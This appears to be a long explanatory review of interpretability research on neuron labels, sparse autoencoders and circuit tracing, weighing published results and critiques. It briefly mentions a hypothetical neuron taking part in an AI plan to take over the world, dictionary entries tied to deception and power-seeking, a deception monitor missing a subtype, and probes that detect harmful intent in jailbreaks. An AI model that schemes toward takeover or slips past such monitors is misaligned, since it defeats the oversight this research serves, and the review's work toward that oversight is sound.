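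The V-shape label does fairly well by this standard because it rules things out, such as round shapes. Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. He proposed this explanation after seeing the examples, but anyone could test it by encoding other words and checking that the neuron doesn't respond. The explanation of the "do it yourself" neuron is harder to defend, because knowing that it responds to "iy" and things that grew out of "iy" would not have let anybody predict that phrase.

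On 10 November Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which includes prediction tests of this kind. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description then predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

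This test is fairly easy when the comparison passages are random. If a neuron responds only to penalty shoot-outs, the label "sport" is far too broad, but it will still separate the neuron's passages from most random ones. If a neuron is rarely active, a label can have high accuracy and still produce many false alarms, as can a detector of rare harmful messages.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a similar weakness, since its instructions specify low-activation examples that are unrelated to the description. In another of its tests, a judge sees a sentence that strongly activates one component and has to pick that component's description out of five. Vague descriptions do worse in this test because they also seem to fit other components' sentences, but the four wrong descriptions are again unrelated to the sentence.

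Two further tests by Tigges and colleagues are harder to pass with a vague description. In the first, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something specific, though a description could pass by capturing only one of a neuron's meanings. In the second, the researchers ablated a neuron, which worsened the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The result is encouraging because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model, but it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

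A more convincing test would fix each description first, then use it to predict activations on new text from other sources, including weak activations and near misses. For the shoot-out neuron, near misses would be passages about other parts of a football match. Researchers could also create fake neurons by mixing the top passages of two unrelated neurons, then have the same tool write one description for each fake neuron. If these descriptions predicted held-out activations about as well as those of real neurons, the descriptions would be too broad to mean much.

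Using text from other sources matters especially for safety, because one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, which ordinary text may not contain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, argues that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the prompts researchers use. As of 28 November, inneratom-ai had promised a labelling study to test the 90% figure but had not published it.

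### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who is sceptical of ever fully understanding a model, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

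The companion paper partly answers him. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's roles by what happens inside the network, and treat similarity of meaning among its activating texts as secondary. They trace which components drive the neuron in each context and which ones use its output, then group the contexts into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. Having a single or dominant mode is a clearer criterion than having "one main job". But Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title suggests.

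Other groups get different answers by counting in other ways. *NeuronScope*, which splits a neuron's responses into clusters of similar meaning, found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, sorted neurons in Qwen3.8-27B by how much they respond to language, topic and abstract patterns such as a tipping point. He concluded that a neuron rarely detects only one thing. That conclusion is hard to check because he has not disclosed how he built his map of the neurons.

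Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Both were at Anthropic, Shone as part of its fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These results support Cammarata's view that many mixtures only look arbitrary, and suggest that descriptions written only from a neuron's inputs will often miss what it contributes to the output.

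Nanda also worries that researchers may understand only part of what a neuron does, without being able to guarantee the full picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Better labels don't answer this objection, because a list of them would include both neurons without revealing the plan.

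The number of neurons involved makes this worse. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. However, the model is a mixture of experts, which divides each MLP into many small ones and uses a few of them for each token, and the test left out one expert that is always active. inneratom-ai calculated that once that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8%.

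inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The *number* of neurons per token still grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has so many more of them. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-MLP models, though by only 1.4 times in one of them. This is the group's first post on LessWrong and needs checking by others. If it holds up, the amount that researchers have to read for each token grows with the model, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

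Other critics of the essay made similar points. Potts called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He and Cammarata may both be right, since researchers could understand most of a model's individual parts without understanding how they work together.

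Flagging a known property requires much less than this, and individual neurons are already of some use for it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, without training or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

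## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses?

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known alternative to reading neurons one by one. They rewrite a layer's activations as sums of items from a learned dictionary, and researchers hope each item will stand for one concept the model uses. Researchers have put so much effort and computing power into this method that its record is a good test of whether interpretability mainly needs scaling.

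### How the method works

The training data are activations that researchers record from one layer while the model processes a large amount of text. An encoder converts each list of activations into a longer list that is mostly zeros, called the sparse code, and a decoder converts the code back. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, works in three steps:

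1. Encode: *fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)*
2. Decode: *x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*
3. Score: *loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)*

Here x is the list of activations at one token position, x̂ is the reconstruction, and n is the number of entries in the dictionary. Entry i has encoder weights eᵢ, a constant bᵢ that sets its threshold, and a direction dᵢ in activation space. Its activation fᵢ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The list c is the same for every input, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity term, which grows with the total activation. λ sets how much the sparsity term counts. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to lower the average loss.

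Papers usually call the dictionary's entries "features", but "entry" is a safer word because the entries may not match the features the model uses.

For example, suppose the dictionary for the two-neuron network contains exactly the network's three feature directions, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, doubles it and subtracts 1. When only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, −2 and −2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the code (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns 1 × A, which exactly matches the original activations. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1, all from the sparsity term.

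When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The code is then (0, 0, 0), so the decoder outputs zero and the error is about 1. Adding a fourth entry, D = (0.5, 0.87), which is active only when A and B occur together, gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.1. A better encoder that activated A and B at full strength would also reconstruct the input perfectly, but its sparsity term would be 0.2, so training favours D. The entry for A is then inactive on an input that contains A, so anyone using that entry to detect A would miss these cases. Adding D lowers the loss even though the resulting dictionary describes the network's features less well.

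Newer variants mostly change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each dictionary entry. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. Transcoders, a related tool, predict a component's output from its input, and researchers use them to trace circuits.

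### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

Some of the entries were impressive. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to mistakes in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to typing errors in English prose. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in code that had none. Most entries also did not duplicate individual neurons, since 82% of a sample had no neuron whose activations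 correlated with theirs above 0.3. The team also found entries related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned that a model can have a concept of lying without lying.

The best support for the engineering view is that the training loss fell at a predictable rate as computing power increased. But many of the entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead entries rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left the largest with about 12 million live entries, so Amodei's later figure of over 30 million features seems to include dead ones.

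The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own entry depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. The chance reached 50% when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live entries, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

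The team also described limits that a bigger budget would not remove. Some features may be spread across several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of them. The sparsity term also makes the autoencoder underestimate activations. In the small example, reducing A's activation from 1 to 0.95 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the loss from 0.1 to 0.0975. Most importantly, nobody has a list of Claude's real features to compare the dictionary with. The team could study very precisely how to lower the loss, but wrote that it was unclear whether this addressed what they cared about.

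### Good reconstructions from the wrong parts

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance:

*explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)*

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The Claude dictionaries scored at least 0.65, which leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the part an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can contain useful information, such as whether a prompt has harmful intent. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to detect this intent. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, probes trained on an autoencoder's reconstructions did significantly worse than probes trained on the original activations.

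An autoencoder may also build the part of an activation that it does reconstruct from the wrong concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. They then looked for the dictionary entry closest to each true feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

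When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a BatchTopK entry with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

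*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports an even lower recovery rate with 256 artificial features. None of its 200 trained autoencoders recovered every feature, and together they achieved 0.42% of the possible matches, although their reconstruction error was close to the minimum. The matching rule was strict, and the codes had about ten times as many active entries as there were true features present, which makes accurate reconstruction easier. A tighter limit on the number of active entries might therefore have improved recovery.

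Artificial data leave out many of the complexities of language models, such as features that tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding these complexities would make the task harder. TopK's success on the artificial data shows that autoencoders can find the right features under some conditions, but nobody can check whether those conditions hold in a real model.

### Different runs, different entries

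To test a dictionary's stability, researchers train it again with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of independently trained dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their entries, while two of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries to compare, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched entries had accurate descriptions, so any single run misses concepts that people would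 recognise.

Larger dictionaries may not settle on the right answer. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, but adding entries reduced it, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow. TopK autoencoders were also less stable than the older kind with a sparsity term, although TopK did best with artificial features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in either almost all of the other runs or almost none. GPT-2 is a small model, the dictionaries had only 16,384 entries, and the researchers compared decoder directions alone, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress since 2025.

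More usefully, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries. Descriptions of unstable entries mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Different runs also seemed to divide the same region of activation space in different ways, which suggests that they captured similar information. The team built more stable dictionaries by pooling several runs and keeping the entries that reappeared most often, and these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as before.

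More computing power can therefore reduce instability, at least in a small model. But the unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and some could represent rare, dangerous concepts. Their small average effect on predictions is weak evidence against this. Keeping only the reproducible entries could remove the ones a safety team is looking for.

### Splitting and absorption

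A dictionary's size also affects how it divides concepts into entries. Of three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting, and it isn't necessarily an error, since the larger dictionary may represent the same concept in more detail.

Absorption is a more serious fault. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which an entry that seems to mean "starts with the letter L" can stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific entry activates instead. Entry D displaced entry A in much the same way in the two-neuron example. The general entry's description looks right on nearly all the passages that activate it, and it is hard to predict where the entry will wrongly stay inactive. If a dictionary had one entry for deception and another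 for a particular kind of deception, a monitor that tracked only the first could miss that kind.

Newer designs have reduced this problem. Smith and colleagues, who are pessimistic about sparse autoencoders overall, thought Matryoshka autoencoders had made substantial progress on absorption with a fairly small change to the loss. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency penalty across training examples and reports the lowest rates of absorption and splitting among methods that keep high reconstruction quality. The comparison excludes Matryoshka autoencoders because their reconstruction quality is too low, so reducing absorption can still mean worse reconstruction.

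### Tests with random networks

If readable entries are evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, there should be far fewer of them in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on each trained model and on several random versions of it. One version was the model before any training, and others had the trained weights replaced with random numbers of a similar size.

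A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked. Scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, particularly in larger models, as were the usual measures of reconstruction. The scores fell to roughly chance level in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

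Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve patterns already present in text. Even with random weights, a network generally gives the same word the same starting vector, and an autoencoder can find an entry for that word. Trained and random networks did differ on one measure, how widely an entry's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later entries represent more abstract concepts. In random networks most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

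Korznikov and colleagues used a real model, Gemma-2-2B, and made the autoencoder partly random instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a looser "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are their headline comparisons:

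| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps make the baselines look more random than they were. The soft-frozen version came closest on reconstruction and on changing facts, but it can still learn quite a lot, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. With fully fixed decoder directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The description test was also easy, because it compared passages that activated an entry with random passages.

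The results still undermine much of the usual evidence for the method. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting autoencoders themselves. A readable entry in a trained model may well reflect something the model learned, but being readable doesn't prove that it does.

### SAEBench and the problem of measuring progress

Developers usually compare new variants using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In one test, a classifier has to identify a property of a text, such as its language, from only a few entries. In another, researchers try to change the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others, such as which language people speak there.

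*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests by repeating them on the same autoencoder, tracking scores during training, and using artificial data with known features. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did badly. The first checks whether removing the entries for one concept harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones. The second checks whether removing entries can correct a biased classifier. When each test removed 500 entries, scores fell as training went on, as if untrained autoencoders were better. At one setting, repeating the first test on an unchanged autoencoder changed its score by about 23% of the average.

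The most reliable test trains classifiers on 113 datasets, compared with five in the original SAEBench version. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% between repeats, and it could distinguish very different designs. Similar designs were much harder to rank. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between versions that were clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be excellent even when the entries are wrong. On several other measures, the best-scoring version was different for each seed.

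This weakens the claim that *C²R* and other new variants are getting closer to a model's real concepts, although Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. It also weakens the case for simply scaling up. A larger budget lets a team try more designs, but that won't reliably lead to a better one if the test results depend largely on chance.

### Simple classifiers do better

Without a list of the true features, researchers can still test autoencoders on a practical task and compare them with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for probes, using the 113 datasets that were later used in Chanin's preferred test. The tasks ranged from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

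The researchers trained some probes on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and others directly on the model's activations. They then simulated an engineer who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced examples, the engineer would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes were sometimes better on individual tasks, but the engineer couldn't predict when reliably enough to benefit from choosing them.

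Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to help more when data were poor, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half the examples. None of these conditions produced a meaningful average gain. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

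Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety problem, and it contributed to their disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They wanted a detector for harmful intent that would still work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained on 4,046 prompts that included some jailbreaks, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources that included different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

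Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, including in the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues offered two explanations. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the ordinary probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the autoencoder failed to find it. In either case, the ordinary probe worked better and needed less computation.

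Smith and colleagues also pointed to negative results from other groups. Farrell and colleagues had tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by altering dictionary entries, and Wu and colleagues, who created the AxBench benchmark, had compared methods of steering a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues considered no single result decisive, but the shortage of clear wins concerned them. Most of the successes they knew of that included a proper comparison were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a code for text patterns). They stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

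### The case for using autoencoders to explore

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts most of these results but argues that they test autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a topic starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen. A probe needs labelled examples of that concept and unsurprisingly does well when it has them. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unsuspected cause of bias in a model's decisions. The paper surveys positive results and finds that they come from this kind of search.

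A sparse autoencoder helped DeepMind's team find a fault in its own data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and the team saw from the dictionary entries that they also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting brackets. The team corrected the data before making its main comparison, which the autoencoder lost. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem by other means, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find faults in datasets as successfully as the autoencoders had.

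Templeton and colleagues reported another advantage of dictionary entries over probes. For each concept they tested, they built a probe from the same few examples they had used to find a dictionary entry. They could not tell what any probe direction meant from the text that activated it, and most of the directions failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the dictionary entry succeeded. This is compatible with the poor results with scarce data in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which measured classification rather than steering. But the comparison covered only a few concepts, and Templeton and colleagues said they did not yet know whether the advantage mattered in practice.

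Even the critics see some use for the method. Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who reported the negative probing results, says that a future kind of autoencoder might be useful even if current ones are not.

The weaknesses of autoencoders matter less in this kind of exploration. If an entry suggests a cause for some behaviour, engineers can test it by changing the model's input or activations, and if the suggestion is wrong, they have lost only time. Another run would have produced a different list, but that matters little here, and several runs may even turn up more leads. However, exploration cannot show that a concept is missing from the model. Autoencoders find common concepts first, so the ones they miss are mostly rare, and testers are also unlikely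 to come across those by chance.

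## Can circuit tracing explain how a model reached an answer?

How a model gets from a question to an answer depends on how its parts affect each other, so even perfect labels for every neuron or dictionary entry would not explain it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out these effects for one prompt at a time. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tried it on a small 18-layer model and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

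In one example, the researchers gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it finished the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is made up, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym and probably had to build it from the words. The researchers wanted to know how it did this.

### Building a stand-in for the model

The MLPs are the hardest part of a transformer to trace, because their neurons can respond to several things and the function inside them makes their output hard to divide among its causes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active entries from a large dictionary. Theirs is a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

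1. Read: *aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)*
2. Write: *ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ*

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, Eₖ contains the encoder weights, and aₖ lists the activations of that layer's entries. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below the entry's threshold. D₁ₖ contains the weights from layer 1's entries to layer k, and ŷₖ is the predicted MLP output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the prediction error while keeping most entries inactive. Letting an entry write to many layers simplifies the circuits, since the same concept doesn't need a new entry in each layer.

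The largest dictionaries had 10 million entries for the small model and 30 million for Claude. When the researchers replaced all of the small model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, this "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded those the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80% confident. The match improved as the dictionaries grew, which supports the engineering view.

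To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the stand-in. They measure the difference between each transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output, then add it back as a constant. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, they add 3. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. The corrected stand-in then matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

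However, it would match just as exactly if the transcoder had predicted 2 and the correction were 8. So an exact match is not evidence that the stand-in works the same way as the model, and the correction may be wrong once the input changes. The researchers acknowledge this and compare the corrected stand-in to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is accurate near one point but less so further away.

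### Drawing and reading the graph

With the attention weights and corrections fixed, each entry affects later ones only through multiplication and addition, so its direct influence is easy to calculate:

*influence of entry s on entry t = aₛ × wₛₜ*

The weight wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the attention heads. If an entry for "Digital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to an entry that promotes the letter D, it contributes 1 to that entry's input. The entry's total input before the threshold is the sum of the contributions from everything earlier.

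The result is an attribution graph, a map of what influenced what on one prompt. It includes the prompt's tokens, the active entries, the possible outputs and the corrections. The graph doesn't show what influenced a correction, so when an important influence comes from one, researchers can't trace it further back.

About a hundred entries are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts of the graph with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes (the items the graph connects), with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

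People then have to label the remaining entries by looking at the text that activates each one, the tokens it promotes and the entries it is connected to. The team sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. It also combined entries into groups. For example, it grouped three entries that responded to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, because only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt. None of the automated grouping methods the team tried covered everything it needed, so this step depends on the judgement of skilled staff. Some of the groups were loose. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the group of entries related to him included one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

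The finished graph for the acronym has three main routes, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates entries that promote its first letter in the right position. Those entries then activate entries for saying "DAG", which raise the score of that output. Other entries represent being inside an acronym and having already written the N.

The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads attend to, but the method can't confirm this because it holds attention fixed. Its graphs can include the information that moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. The reason could be the most important part of the answer to a question like "why did the model ignore the warning in the prompt?"

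### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. They change a group of entries and measure the effect on later entries and the output. For the acronym, they reversed the sign of each group's activations. Reversing a word's entries weakened the entries for its first letter, and reversing the entries for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the entries for saying "DA". Both results agree with the graph.

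These tests somewhat favored the method. Reversing an activation is a bigger change than removing it, and for each group the researchers chose the range of layers that reduced the output's score the most. They also kept the attention weights fixed, so the tests could not detect any effect through attention. The results are good evidence that the influences run in the direction the graph indicates, but weaker evidence about their size.

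Arithmetic allowed a more precise test. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph contained one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. The researchers suppressed the entries for the 6 in 36, and Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was now correct for 9 + 9, and the size was still about right. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, as in 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The graph seems to show correctly that the routes are separate, but it doesn't predict exactly what happens when one fails.

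The Anthropic team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published were successes. An engineer diagnosing a fault has to explain the prompt on which it occurred, so they can't switch to another prompt when the graph is unreadable, as a researcher studying how models do arithmetic could.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. To claim that a model always builds acronyms this way, researchers would need to know which connections matter across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate a general weight between any two entries, but interference makes many of these weights misleading. For example, two entries that are never active together can have a strong connection that never affects the model's behaviour. For an entry that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to entries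 that were hard to interpret or not clearly related to games.

The team's partial solution was to adjust each weight by how strongly the two entries are active together in ordinary text:

*adjusted weight = wₛₜ × average(aₛ × aₜ) ÷ average(aₜ)*

In this formula, wₛₜ covers only routes that stay at the same position in the text. After the adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense. But if two entries were never active together in the sample, the average of aₛ × aₜ is zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The adjustment would therefore remove a dangerous connection that operates only in rare circumstances, along with the meaningless ones.

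### Shared tools and circuits made of neurons

Circuit tracing has become easier to use since the first papers. Two Anthropic research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed an open-source library called *circuit-tracer*, which Anthropic released and used to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models. The library computes a graph for any model that already has transcoders, displays it and lets users change entries to test it. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. This cooperation removes some of the engineering work, but a new model still needs its own transcoders, which can take considerable effort to train.

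Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons avoids that step. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and built an automated pipeline that traces circuits through neurons. It estimates each neuron's influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. In one task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

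Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error and don't rely on a stand-in that may work differently from the model, but they still need interpretation. An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, intervened directly on neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, rather than clear meanings. The post's gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect worked well for finding candidates but overestimated the effect of large changes. The post covered only one model and a few kinds of prompt, so it is weak evidence about neurons in general.

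### Scar, Simba and 18 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what examples of neuron circuits can prove, starting with one from Cammarata's essay arguing that most neurons are readable. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to the film. With these neurons removed, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

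To solve the riddle, the model has to work out that the story is about Simba before it can name the villain, so the intervention seems to have stopped it halfway through its reasoning. The comparison with random neurons makes it unlikely that removing just any 18 neurons would have had the same effect.

This is evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't establish that all 18 neurons are needed, that no other group could have done the same, or that these neurons do anything similar for other questions. A group can also matter without containing any information about the question, because removing it may deprive the rest of the network of something it always relies on.

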